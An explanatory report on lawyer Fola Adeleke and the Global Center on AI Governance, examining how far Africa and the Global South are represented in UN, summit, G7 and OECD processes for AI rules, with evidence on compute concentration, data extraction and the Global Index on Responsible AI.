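# Fola Adeleke on Global South representation in international AI governance

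## Who Fola Adeleke is and where international AI rules are made

Fola Adeleke is a human rights and information lawyer. He and Rachel Adams founded the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation with roots in South Africa, and he is its executive director. He also leads the Center's African Observatory on Responsible AI, a research and policy project. He and these two bodies argue that the interests of Africa and the wider Global South get too little weight where governments, companies and experts write the rules for AI. Most of the documents in which they argue this have several named authors or none. The Global South means the mostly poorer countries of Africa, Latin America and much of Asia and the Pacific, which have had less say in international rules. The Center often prefers the term "Global Majority", which covers roughly the same countries and refers to the fact that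 most of the world's people live there.

In this debate, compute means the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models. Tombe and Kilungu, in *Priorities for Africa*, put the continent's share of the world's data centres at 2%. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and building one takes a great deal of compute. Data extraction means taking data, or the labour that prepares it, from a place that gets little of the resulting value or control. A typical case would be a firm that pays low wages in Nairobi for labelling training examples and earns its profits elsewhere.

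### From information law to AI

Adeleke worked on access to information, privacy and the duties of companies before he worked on AI. The fullest account of that career is *Fola Adeleke*, a profile by Atlantic Fellows for Social and Economic Equity, a fellowship programme he joined in 2017. It lists a clerkship at South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal, work at the Open Democracy Advice Centre, and a role as head of research at the South African Human Rights Commission, where he led monitoring of the country's compliance with its obligations at UN human rights bodies. He has a doctorate in international economic law from the University of the Witwatersrand. In 2018 Routledge published his book *International Investment Law and Policy in Africa*, which takes a human rights approach to regulating foreign investment and settling investment disputes. He now lives in Canada, where he belongs to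 the Nova Scotia bar, sits on the province's human rights commission and teaches commercial law at Saint Mary's University.

The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), by Adams and Adeleke, dates the Center's founding to early 2024. Adams is chief executive, and both sit on the board. The Center's two flagship projects are the Observatory and the Global Index on Responsible AI, which measures AI governance country by country. The Observatory gathers research, runs courses with African universities and advises governments. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, also appointed it to assess how ready nine countries in southern and eastern Africa were for ethical AI. *Fola Adeleke*, a profile by AI4D, the research programme that funds the Observatory, calls him principal investigator. AI4D's *Rachel Adams* says that he shares that job with her in the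 project's second phase.

Part of the funding for the Center's work comes from members of the group it wants to widen. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) lists Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign ministry as funders of both flagship projects, and Canada and Britain are members of the G7. Google and Meta have commissioned work from the Center, and a privacy director at Meta sits on its advisory board. The Center is therefore not an outsider, though this doesn't make the argument about representation wrong.

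Conference biographies tend to overstate his role in advising governments. MDR Strategy's *Dr. Fola Adeleke*, written for a Toronto conference in February 2026, credits him with having "shaped" the South African and Nigerian AI strategies and a study by the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the African Union's human rights body. The 2024 annual report is more exact. Nigeria's communications minister appointed him to the committee that developed the national strategy, which the government released in August 2024. More than 120 experts took part, according to the Global Inclusive Growth Summit's biography of one of the facilitators. In South Africa, the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research put him, Adams and their colleague Mark Gaffley on the working group for the national strategy. He chairs its workstream on trust and regulation, which looks like a more significant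 role than his Nigerian one. He was an expert contributor to the African Commission's study, taking part in a workshop to validate the draft in May 2024 and giving further comments that October. Adams co-led the drafting of the African Union's own Continental AI Strategy, which is a separate document.

According to the same Toronto biography, he led a report for the Global Partnership on AI, an international body, on whether and how governments should share the data they hold with AI developers. That report, *The Role of Government as a Provider of Data for Artificial Intelligence* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024), lists Ching-Yi Liu and Jhalak Kakkar as the project's leads and Adeleke among the writers. He may well have led a good part of the drafting.

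### Two seats in international bodies

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest professional society for computing, has appointed Adeleke chair of the Africa subcommittee of its Expanding Regions Technology Policy Committee. The committee covers regions that don't have their own ACM policy committee, which for now include Africa. According to ACM's *Expanding Regions Technology Policy Committee*, it makes recommendations for these regions, handles the society's contact with their governments, and determines when a region has enough policy activity and expertise to deserve its own committee. The position gives Adeleke a channel to governments, though they are free to ignore the committee's recommendations.

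Adeleke's other role is closer to the diplomacy. He and Adams are members of the expert working group on interoperability at the AI Governance for Humanity Lab, which the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (UN ODET) runs in Valencia. Interoperability here means making different countries' rules compatible without making them identical, though Tech Policy Press' *Interoperability in AI Governance* found no global agreement on what the word means when applied to rules instead of machines. In *UN launches AI Governance for Humanity Lab in Valencia* (2026), UN ODET announced a white paper that would map the patchwork of existing rules and set out options for cooperation. It planned to offer the paper to UN member states as a contribution to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and warned that the views were the experts' own and not necessarily the UN's. Members of such a group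 can present ideas to governments but have no vote on them.

### The UN processes

The UN is the only place on the list where every state has a seat by right. Its current work on AI goes back to an advisory body that the Secretary-General formed in October 2023, whose members served in a personal capacity. In April 2024, two civil society groups, Global Partners Digital and ECNL (2024), listed a global AI governance framework "endorsed in a universal setting" among the functions then under discussion. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), that September. The report reflected a majority consensus, and members did not have to endorse every point. Its seven recommendations inspired the states then adopting the Global Digital Compact, according to the OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*.

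The Compact is an annex to the Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024. In it, states commit to narrowing the digital divide, governing data fairly and cooperating on AI. It is a political agreement, not a treaty, so a state that ignores it breaks no law. Every African government had a seat in the negotiation, but African advocates still did not get the text they wanted, which matters for the argument about representation. In Research ICT Africa's *Harnessing global cooperation*, the institute's director, Alison Gillwald, regretted a "significant erosion" of the principles of equity and redress in the final version, though she allowed that reaching any consensus was perhaps a triumph.

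UN bodies also differ in whether they are multilateral, with only states taking part, or multistakeholder, with companies, researchers and civil society included as well. The working group on data governance that grew out of the Compact is evenly split, with 27 state members and 27 others, according to IISD's *Working Group on Data Governance at All Levels Established* (2025). It produces recommendations for the General Assembly.

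A General Assembly resolution of August 2025 then created two bodies meant to work together. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence for governments and does not prescribe policy. Its 40 members serve as individuals. Geness reports in *UN Dialogue on AI will write rules, Africa cannot be a spectator* that they were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates across 140 countries. Tombe and Kilungu count eight Africans among the 40.

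The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is open to all member states and other participants, and first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. It can set agendas, build shared expectations of how states should behave, and perhaps prepare the ground for UN resolutions. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* explains that the Dialogue is not a regulator and has no mandate to make binding decisions, so Geness's headline, taken literally, is wrong about it.

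### Summits and clubs

The government hosting each AI summit decides whom to invite and steers the agenda, so both may change with the host. Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, followed by summits in Seoul, Paris and, in February 2026, New Delhi. At each summit, the governments present usually issue a declaration and AI companies make voluntary promises. Governments can decline to sign the declaration, as the United States and Britain did in Paris in 2025.

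Africans have been at these summits from the start. Rise Networks, the Nigerian organisation behind *Of Guardrails Sandboxes Human Centred Innovation* (2024), took part at Bletchley Park, and ICEGOV's short biography *Olubunmi Ajala* lists its subject as Nigeria's delegate in Britain, Seoul and Paris. A better complaint than outright exclusion is that attendance depends on an invitation, and guests have less control over the text than the host. The agenda has also changed with the host. The New Delhi summit treated AI as a route to development as well as a safety problem, according to Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda*, though Nalwoga (2026) still saw a gap in African representation there.

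Only seven countries belong to the G7: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States. The European Union also attends. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced guiding principles and a code of conduct, both voluntary, for organisations that develop advanced AI. Other countries can join a group of supporters, but the G7 members negotiated the text.

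The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a larger group of mostly rich countries, and a new country can join only if the existing members agree. Its 2019 AI Principles are a recommendation with political weight but no legal force, and non-members can sign up to them, as Egypt has. The Global Partnership on AI began as a separate body whose experts wrote reports on practical questions. It merged with the OECD in mid-2024, and the OECD now attaches a disclaimer to reports planned before then, saying that they do not reflect its members' positions (OECD, *Working Group on Data Governance*). Adeleke's report on government data, the only publication from these groups that bears his name, is from that period, so the members took no position on it.

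Before the Bletchley summit, GovAI's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* grouped the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership as forums that exclude the Global South. That is clearly right for the G7 but too broad for the other two, since Mexico, Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica belong to the OECD, and India was a founding member of the Global Partnership. The description is much more accurate for Africa, which has had contact with the OECD although it has no members there. In November 2024, Adams and Adeleke were expert contributors at a three-day OECD–African Union workshop on carrying out the continental strategy.

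None of these forums can bind anyone, but a seat in them is still worth having, partly because lawmakers borrow from their work. The European Union's AI Act is binding law, and its definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's. An African company that wants to sell an AI product in Europe therefore has to meet a law whose key term came from a body where no African government had a vote. The case for caring about representation in voluntary forums depends to a fair degree on how often this happens, which is harder to say.

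### Which views are his

There is surprisingly little evidence of what Adeleke himself thinks about these forums. The evidence falls into three levels, and there is less of it at each level closer to him.

Most of the case appears in institutional documents rather than in Adeleke's own words. The African Observatory on Responsible AI's *Submission to the UN call for written input*, prepared for the Global Dialogue, is the Observatory's statement following a consultation. It names Adeleke only in the list of people who attended, alongside staff of Google and Meta. As head of the project, he presumably agrees with what it sends to the UN, but the statement is not a quotation from him.

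In their founders' note, Adams and Adeleke set a goal of placing African and Global Majority voices "at the very heart of AI governance", but they don't explain who keeps those voices out or how. The Global Center on AI Governance lists 16 analysis pieces and policy briefs for the year to February 2026. Adeleke is a named author of two, both with co-authors: one on generative AI in poorer countries and a training playbook for data protection authorities. The sharpest language about power in that annual report is in a message from Adams alone, who objects to the future of AI taking shape "in spaces far removed from the people most affected".

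Most of what he has signed alone is about other subjects. His closing message in the same report sets out planned work on labour, children's rights, surveillance and whether African states can enforce AI laws. He comes closest to the subject of representation when he remarks that the global conversation about data "too often overlooks perspectives from the Global South", but this is more about evidence than about who has a seat where rules are made. His Atlantic Fellows for Social and Economic Equity profile doesn't mention AI. In it, he argues that companies should have a positive duty to protect people, communities and the environment, beyond the duty to avoid harm, and that tax evasion and profit shifting deserve attention as causes of inequality.

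Two web searches found no statement on the AI summits in Adeleke's own name, although a photograph places him at the one in New Delhi. His closing message and his fellowship statement don't mention the G7 or the OECD. Checking those two texts is weaker evidence that he has said nothing about either body than a full search would be. He may have discussed them in a talk or an interview, since the Center's team of 13 reports more than 70 speaking engagements in the year. Oluwanifise Samuel Adeleke, who wrote about the Global South and AI governance in the *Hull Law Review*, is a different person.

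## The case made in submissions and papers

The African Observatory on Responsible AI makes the case most fully, in a ten-part submission written for the Global Dialogue in 2026. Three other texts add detail. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, explain why a shortage of compute matters for safety. Adams and colleagues, in the Global Partnership on AI's report on government data, give the best example of data extraction. Adeleke's signed message in the Global Center on AI Governance's latest annual report adds one remark about missing evidence. He is the seventh of 25 authors on the safety paper and one of nine writers of the data report, so of the three, only the message is his alone.

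### How the argument runs

Together, these texts make the following argument, though none sets out all of it in order. A few states and firms hold most of the capability and capital needed to build AI. Africa supplies data, labour and minerals but gets little of the resulting value. Those states and firms also have the most influence over the rules, which they write for the problems they know. Africans therefore have little part in designing or governing AI, and each exclusion makes the other harder to undo.

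Few people would dispute that AI capability is concentrated, but the claim about extraction needs more support. The Observatory gives little, and doesn't estimate how much value Africa loses. It describes Africans as data producers and the continent as a source of critical minerals, and asks for fair wages, action on child labour in mining and a fair share of the economic value.

Adams and colleagues describe a 2018 deal in which the facial recognition company CloudWalk agreed to provide Zimbabwe's government with a biometric ID system ahead of national elections, and obtained the national database of Zimbabwean faces. Such a database is valuable because face-analysis software has often done badly on dark skin. Segun and colleagues cite a 2018 test in which the error rate was 34.7% for dark-skinned women and 0.8% for light-skinned men. Zimbabwe had no law on personal data or its transfer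 abroad to protect its citizens. The account of the deal is based on a digest by MISA Zimbabwe, a media freedom group, and doesn't cover what CloudWalk later did with the faces.

The longer case studies in the same report complicate the picture. A British hospital trust gave Google's DeepMind the health records of 1.6 million patients without following existing safeguards, although Britain had both a data protection law and a regulator. In Nigeria, the government gave its welfare database to a contractor, which used an algorithm to choose who would get cash during the pandemic, and some people who should have qualified were left out. Weak oversight seems to explain much of the harm in both cases. A country's poverty makes weak oversight more likely, but rich countries can have it too, and an African government can harm its own citizens without any foreign firm taking the data.

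Even a willing government would find it hard to charge a fair price for its data. According to Adams and colleagues, the value of data depends on who processes it, and public records are often so fragmented that a developer must spend money on them before they are worth anything. Rather than simply keeping data at home, they recommend attaching conditions to data partnerships so that some later returns serve a public purpose. They favour a presumption that data should flow if it is neither personal nor restricted, and they criticise some laws for dealing with where data is stored but neglecting when and how a government should share it. Four of their eight principles concern when to share data, and require public benefit, accountability for the AI system, participation of the people whose data it is, and equitable terms. The other four concern how to share it, and require transparency, security,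 using no more data than necessary, and respect for privacy and human rights.

Segun and colleagues argue that Africa could not catch up with North America, Europe or East Asia even if it put all its present computing resources into larger models. They call this "computational poverty" and say that it forces the continent to depend on foreign technology. It also makes it difficult for African groups to run the complex automated tests on frontier models that are a core part of the work of government AI safety institutes. A group that can't test a model has less evidence to bring to a meeting about that model's risks.

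The reverse argument, that exclusion from rule-making widens the gap in capability, is weaker because forums that issue voluntary principles mostly don't affect who gets chips and investment. Africa would probably be short of compute even with full representation in all of them.

The claim that global rules are made for other people's problems also needs more evidence. The Observatory states that global frameworks "assume similarity in AI governance challenges across regions", but doesn't name one that does. Segun and colleagues make a narrower claim, that a focus on technical safety may leave out social and economic effects. Yet they sort Africa's risks using the categories of the International AI Safety Report 2025, which they call the gold standard in the field, and the risks fit those categories. The criticism is therefore stronger when it is about which risks are emphasised. Adeleke's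 remark about overlooked Global South perspectives is similar. It introduces research on data governance and AI in South Africa and Nigeria in the Global Center's annual report, alongside work on training data in Australia, Brazil and Japan.

Other Africans make much the same case. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, records African participants warning that limited compute, talent concentrated elsewhere and missing languages could sideline the continent.

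### The African safety agenda

Segun and colleagues divide risks into malicious use, malfunction, and systemic risk, which means harm from AI's broader effects on society. Their examples of malicious use include police facial recognition in Uganda, which activists fear because of the government's human rights record, and scammers in Ghana who use deepfakes to impersonate relatives and steal mobile money. They also list dependence on foreign suppliers under malicious use, citing Huawei's plan to invest $430 million in African data centres. Other examples have little to do with AI. Attacks on health workers during the 2018–2020 Ebola outbreak, for instance, show that false rumours can be deadly, but not that AI made them worse.

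On malfunction, the authors point to models trained mainly on American and European data and to power cuts that could interrupt diagnostic tools. Their best evidence concerns content moderation. Meta's algorithm for the Middle East and North Africa wrongly flagged posts 77% of the time in 2020, while its moderation in Ethiopia missed hate speech during the Tigray war.

Africa's position differs most from that of rich countries on systemic risks. Kenya, Ghana and other English-speaking countries have built outsourcing industries on plentiful labour, and automation lets foreign firms do that work more cheaply at home. These countries could lose a route to development before they have gained much from it. The authors also expect demand for newer chips to send more discarded hardware to sites such as Agbogbloshie in Accra, though they don't estimate how much of the current waste comes from AI.

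Their response is a five-part plan:

- Governments would base AI policy on human rights, with legal safeguards and a say for the communities affected. The intended outcome is that every AI system used or built in Africa upholds fundamental rights.
- An African AI Safety Institute would test locally developed models, study regional risks and seek enough compute to evaluate frontier models. It would also put African priorities into international discussions.
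- Schools, online courses and public campaigns would teach people how AI works and how to recognise misinformation made with it.
- An early warning system would look for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation in real time, on social media, messaging services and radio. Benchmarks in more than 25 African languages would measure how well it worked.
- The African Union would hold an annual forum with an initial mandate of at least ten years. It would publish a yearly report on risks and incidents, draft model regulations and negotiate collectively with technology companies.

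The institute looks like the most useful part, because it would produce the evidence that African delegations now lack. The early warning system is the riskiest. Segun and colleagues themselves warn that many African leaders have a poor record of tolerating opposition, and a system that scans private messaging for "incendiary narratives" would be very useful to such a leader. They want journalists and community groups to receive the warnings as well as the authorities, but don't settle who would run the system. They also don't estimate what the plan would cost. But most of it needs the agreement of African governments and funders rather than of the G7 or the UN, so African institutions could begin before they are better represented in those bodies.

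### What the Observatory asks of the UN

The submission is mostly about what others should do, and its simplest demands are procedural. The Observatory wants the UN to pay for travel and logistics, because self-funded attendance favours established organisations. It also wants working sessions in African cities and elsewhere in the Global South, with remote participation organised around regional hubs. These measures would cost far less than a data centre, and they would bring in people whom a formal seat for their government doesn't help, such as data labellers and speakers of less-resourced languages. Because attending doesn't guarantee influence, the Observatory also asks the UN to track and publish whose input shaped final decisions. A secretariat could do this by logging each proposal and recording whether it was included in the text, and why. That would be fairly easy for a summary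 written by officials. It would be harder for a negotiated text, because several delegations may want the same sentence and some may prefer not to reveal what they traded for it.

To meet the demand for region-specific evidence, the Scientific Panel would assess public attitudes, access, use, capabilities and safety testing region by region, and the Dialogue would work from those findings instead of a global average. A survey described in the Global Center's annual report, based on 3,095 interviews in South Africa, found that around two-thirds of people had a very limited understanding of what "AI" refers to. Such evidence could matter because a rule that protects people by telling them when they are dealing with AI would be less useful to those with little understanding of the term than to those who know it.

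In two sentences, the Observatory proposes a dedicated global compute fund for the Global South, particularly fragile states, along with support for locally relevant systems and a strategy for spreading AI use. Governments or companies would presumably pay into the fund, which would buy machines or computing time for researchers and public bodies. Renting time from American or Chinese cloud companies would be quick but would continue the dependence that Segun and colleagues object to. Building data centres would give more control, but would need reliable power and cooling water on a continent where many people already lack water, and the Observatory itself worries about the environmental impact of compute. It doesn't say whether it prefers renting or building, who should pay or how large the fund should be. A modest fund could probably support safety testing and the adaptation of existing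 models to African languages, but training frontier models would cost far more.

A convention on AI and human and peoples' rights would be a treaty binding the states that ratify it. Its wording echoes the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which protects peoples as well as individuals and includes a people's right to dispose freely of its natural resources. A similar approach to AI might give a community a claim over data about it, which individual privacy rights don't easily provide. The Observatory concedes that such protections would be hard to achieve in the current political climate. It also warns in the submission that rules aimed mainly at states may miss the real target, large companies operating across borders. That warning applies to the convention itself, which would reach those companies only if the states where they are based joined it and then regulated them.

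Cross-border redress faces the same obstacle. Someone in Kenya harmed by a model built in California would need a body that could hear the complaint, a way to get evidence from the company and a way to make it pay. The Observatory calls for a global framework but doesn't specify any of these. As an interim step, it suggests strengthening the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a non-governmental scheme, but doesn't explain how the fund would help someone who had been harmed. Its suggestion that the UN work with Africa's national human rights institutions is more practical, since those bodies could at least take up complaints in their own countries.

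### Flexible rules and enforceable standards

Early in the submission, the Observatory asks the Dialogue not to pursue "granular, prescriptive rules". It prefers shared principles, an inventory of good practices and flexible frameworks that African countries can fit to their own circumstances. This may conflict with its later request that the UN go beyond convening and mandate minimum standards for developing and deploying AI that are "globally acceptable and enforceable".

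A short list of red lines could bind all countries while letting each choose how to enforce them. Countries could all ban the use of AI to identify and punish peaceful protesters, for example, and each decide whether a court, a data protection authority or a human rights commission hears the case. Human rights treaties already work roughly like this, and the Observatory asks for red lines grounded in human rights.

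"Minimum standards for AI development and deployment" covers much more than red lines. The Observatory names fairness, transparency and security as principles, but nobody can enforce "fairness" against a developer without granular rules on what to measure and what result counts as a failure. The submission also doesn't list any red lines, so a reader can't tell whether the minimum standards are meant to be the same thing. Red lines with flexible implementation therefore reconcile the two demands only if the mandatory part stays small, and the Observatory hasn't committed to that.

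Enforcement is the other gap. The Dialogue can't make binding decisions, and what the Observatory is asking it to help bring about would need a treaty or national laws. Adeleke treats African states' ability to enforce such laws as an open question. In the Global Center's annual report, he announces a study of that question, with Kenya as the test case.

The Observatory calls the lack of a coherent institutional framework Africa's most significant governance challenge. The continent has many national and regional frameworks, but they lack clear, enforceable mandates at the continental level. Initiatives start from nothing, run out of money and collapse, and the next ones do the same. Promising AI projects rarely get past the pilot stage. This admission is fairly damaging to the view that Africa's exclusion has purely external causes, because a continent without a settled position would struggle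 to use more seats well. It also counts against relying on flexible frameworks at the global level, since the Observatory says non-binding coordination has failed in Africa.

The submission's proposed remedy is a permanent body, either a new one or one built on existing institutions such as the African Union's development agency and Smart Africa, an alliance for digital development. It concludes by favoring strengthening and connecting existing platforms, which seems the better choice given its account of what happens to new initiatives.

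### The consultation and the companies

The Observatory published the names of the 44 people who attended its consultation. Fourteen of them, including Adeleke and Adams, work for the Global Center. Eleven are at universities, four work for Meta and one works for Google. The public bodies represented were Uganda's data protection office, South Africa's Human Rights Commission and Somalia's fisheries ministry. Judging by the affiliations, nobody came on behalf of data labellers or content moderators, although the submission lists both among the groups that global discussions neglect. The submission is good evidence of what a well-connected group of specialists wants, but it can't show what Africans in general want, or that the exclusion it describes has had the claimed effects.

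Both companies have also been clients of the Global Center. According to its annual report, Google commissioned a training toolkit for African data protection authorities and model frameworks, including for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. In his message, Adeleke says that the Center will also hold events with Google on the priorities for South Africa's national AI policy, which he is helping to write. Meta's public policy team commissioned the Center's *Toward AI Governance Alignment in Africa, Middle East, and Türkiye (AMET) Region* (2026), a 54-page comparison of national approaches. The Center had earlier studied AI in Africa for Meta. In the UN submission, the Observatory recommends its "work on AI Governance alignment in the AMET region" as necessary background. It is apparently referring to the Meta-commissioned report, and it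 doesn't mention Meta's role.

The main safeguard is disclosure. The attendance list gives each person's employer, and the Global Center's annual report describes the commissions and lists both companies as partners. In the report, the Center also promises "intellectual independence over promotional or paid content", but only for its online publication, *The Algorithmic Review*. Adams calls the Center independent, but that description doesn't set out a procedure for handling conflicts of interest.

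The submission's wording doesn't show whether the companies influenced it. Large technology firms often favour flexible frameworks and rules that work across borders, and the Observatory asks for both. But it gives its own reasons, such as helping African businesses expand into neighbouring countries, and it also asks for action on monopoly and for large corporations to be held accountable for harm across borders. An attendance list doesn't show whose comments changed the draft, but the Observatory could show this by publishing the kind of record it wants the UN to keep.

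## What counts and indices show about membership, compute and protection

A 2024 count by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI supports the claim that much of the world has no part in writing AI rules. The body checked each UN member's participation in seven international initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries belonged to all of them, and 118 of the 193 members, or 61%, belonged to none.

### The count of seven initiatives

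The sample consisted of the OECD's and the G20's AI principles, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, a 2022 declaration by ministers of the Global Partnership on AI, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. A country generally counted as a party if it had endorsed the text in its own name. Membership of the European Union or the African Union was not enough. The results differ enormously by region:

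| UN regional group | Members | In none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |

The seven countries that belong to all seven initiatives are the members of the G7. No other country could have reached that total, because one of the initiatives is a statement by G7 ministers that only members could endorse. Two more countries belong to six initiatives, and since neither is in the G7, the one they lack must be the G7 statement. Without that statement, nine countries would belong to every initiative, so the figure of seven mostly reflects which initiatives were sampled.

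The figure of 118 doesn't have this problem. Dropping the G7 statement would leave it unchanged, because all seven signatories also belong to the other initiatives. But the figure does depend on leaving out the UN. The General Assembly unanimously adopted a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in March 2024, and including it would have reduced the figure to zero.

The count also gives every country the same weight. China, India, Indonesia and Brazil are all in the G20, so the 118 countries hold much less than 61% of the world's people. In slides on its work, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI puts only nine of the 118 among the top 60 AI nations. One could argue that the countries with the technology need to agree first. The Advisory Body accepts that small groups made sense early on, but says their agendas neglect subjects like access to compute, training data and AI in armed conflict.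 It may well be right, but a count of signatures doesn't show what the groups' agendas cover.

The figures date from 2024. Later initiatives can only lower the count of 118 countries that have joined none, because a country that joins one leaves that count permanently. Any of the 118 that signed the Paris or New Delhi declaration would no longer be included. The African Union's continental strategy, which the ITU includes in its list of multilateral initiatives as of June 2025, doesn't lower the count because regional documents are excluded. Later initiatives can also only lower the number of countries that have joined every initiative. Britain and the United States declined to sign the Paris declaration, so adding it would leave at most five.

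### Data centres and models

Compute is also very unevenly distributed, but the divide isn't simply between North and South. According to AI News, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, reports that the United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, rich or poor. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites a separate estimate that the United States has almost half of the world's data centres.

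Together, the two figures imply a world total of roughly 11,000 data centres. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people, but Tombe and Kilungu's 2% share would give it only about 220. Khusoko (2026), a news site, gives mid-2025 figures of 56 for South Africa, 19 for Kenya and 17 for Nigeria. These sources may define a data centre differently, so the total is only a rough guide.

These data centre figures all count buildings. A data centre may be a few racks serving a bank, or it may be a campus full of AI chips, so a count of the chips would be a much better measure of who can train a frontier model. If the largest AI sites are mostly in the United States and China, as seems likely, Africa's share of AI compute is below 2%. The American lead itself depends on one Taiwanese company, TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip.

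Fudan University's summary of the Stanford survey counts 40 top-tier model releases from the United States and 15 from China in 2024, compared with 61 and 15 the year before. These counts don't measure how good the models are or how many people use them. They also don't cover Africa, whose share is probably close to zero. Okolo and Raji cite a forecast that training a leading model will cost $1 billion by 2027, and put internet penetration in Africa at 37%, compared with 67% worldwide.

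China complicates the argument because many classifications treat it as a developing country, and on that definition the Global South includes one of the two leading AI powers. The evidence for concentration is very strong for Africa but much weaker for the Global South as a whole.

### How the Global Index works

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) measured what 135 governments had done about AI between November 2023 and September 2025. Adeleke is the second of seven authors, and his own organisation produces the Index. Coverage depended on where that organisation had partners or could recruit suitable researchers, and governments had no say in whether they were included.

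Before the Index came out, the Global Center on AI Governance advertised more than 100,000 data points and more than 150 researchers in its annual report. The published Index has 68,138 data points and 135 country researchers. The higher researcher count may include reviewers and coordinators. The difference in data points is harder to explain, though reviewers could have discarded some of them later. The published figure is the one to use.

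Each country researcher used public evidence to answer up to 382 questions, and a separate team checked the answers. The Index groups the results into five equally weighted areas: inclusion, ethics and sustainability, labour and skills, trust and safety, and the government's own use of AI. Within each area, government policy makes up 60% of the score, civil society activity 10%, and outside datasets on general conditions, such as the rule of law and digital skills, 30%. A country that got 50 for policy, 20 for civil society and 40 for conditions in every area would score 30 + 2 + 12 = 44 out of 100. A country then loses points if there is credible evidence that its government has used AI in unacceptable ways, such as mass facial recognition or social scoring.

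Two of these choices affect the comparison between rich and poor countries. A poor country with weak courts and expensive phones loses points on general conditions, regardless of its AI policy. The penalty applies to 35 countries, including Canada, Germany, Britain, the United States, Ghana, Kenya and Uganda. It may have the opposite effect, because evidence of misuse is easier to find where journalists and campaigners are free to look for it. Adams and colleagues acknowledge this bias, but think the variety of countries penalised shows that collecting such evidence is feasible.

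### What the Index found

The world average score is about 35, with Global North countries averaging 55 and Global South countries 27. The Global Center on AI Governance's press release, *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, gives Africa an average of 22, the lowest of any region. Six of the 39 African countries score above the world average: Nigeria, Egypt, Kenya, Ghana, Benin and Morocco.

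The regional pattern has large exceptions. Norway comes first with 74.66, but Brazil, with 63.3, is well ahead of the United States, with 53.34. Nigeria scores 45.93, just above New Zealand and a little above China, so a country with few data centres can outscore one of the two leading developers on this measure. The Index defines the Global South as the UN's developing economies, which include Singapore, Saudi Arabia and China, so the average for its poorer members may be lower than 27.

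The main finding about the Global South is that governance is expanding while binding protections remain scarce. Of the 17 policy topics in the Index, the average Global South country covered 2.5 in the first edition and 4.7 in the second, a rise of 83% (88% in the press release). The average Global North country went from 8.2 to 11.1, a rise of 35%. The gap between them grew from 5.7 topics to 6.4, even though the South's percentage rise was larger. Global South countries account for 203 of the 306 newly covered topics, or about two-thirds, but they make up nearly three-quarters of the countries in the Index.

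Where a Global South country had a framework on a topic, it was non-binding in 78% of cases, compared with 42% in the North. The figure for Africa was 79%. Some frameworks are binding. Ethiopia's 2024 data protection law, for example, lets people contest decisions made entirely by machine, and a Peruvian decree prohibits manipulative uses of AI.

Adams and colleagues also recorded 76 gains in enforceability between the two editions, 67 in the North and nine in the South. But 51 of the 76 come from the European Union, mainly from its AI Act, which the Index counts once for each relevant topic in each of 21 member countries. Of the other 25, 16 were in the North and nine in the South. Most of the difference therefore arises because Europe has a body that can legislate for many countries at once and Africa doesn't. That fits the Observatory's complaint about weak continental mandates better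 than a complaint about G7 membership.

The Index also checks for implementation, since even a binding rule can go unused. It found implementation in 45% of cases in the Global South and 66% in the North. The test is lenient, because a single government activity is enough to pass. Seventy countries had run training courses or workshops, while only 28 had an independent oversight body. This may explain why African governments have acted on about 66% of their frameworks on labour and skills but only about 20% of those on ethics and sustainability, since a course on AI skills is much easier to run than an audit of a welfare algorithm.

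The Index thus records governance measures more readily than their effects. A workshop can raise a country's score, but no indicator measures whether people eventually receive benefits that an algorithm wrongly denied them. Some totals also differ between the summary and the main text. For instance, one gives 36 countries with working channels for civil society and the other gives 40. These differences don't alter the findings, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact totals.

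A bigger limitation for Adeleke's case is that the Index has no indicator for seats or votes in international bodies. In their forewords, Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme and Vilas Dhar, who runs the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, partly blame weak bargaining power for the South's results. They may be right, but the Index can't test this because it doesn't measure bargaining power. The Global Center also has an interest in finding a gap, since closing it is the Center's mission, but it publishes the country-level data, so others can check the scores.

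### Evidence on data extraction

The evidence on extraction consists mostly of interviews, legal cases and examples of pay. In March 2026 the Global Center on AI Governance (2026) and the University of Pretoria's Centre for Human Rights launched "Tech Justice in Africa", a report on Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa. Luminate, a philanthropic organisation, funded it. Adeleke was not among the announced speakers. Junck (2026), the Center's head of research, sets out the report's argument in *Rethinking Norm-Setting in Africa’s Digital Present*. She traces the attitudes behind data extraction to the colonial partition of Africa.

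The cases around the report are better evidence of weak enforcement than of extraction. At the launch, according to Khusoko, an official of South Africa's Information Regulator said about 100 staff had to regulate more than three million data processors. Before the country's 2024 elections, three of four large platforms refused to tell civil society groups how they were protecting the vote, arguing that the regulator had no jurisdiction over companies based abroad.

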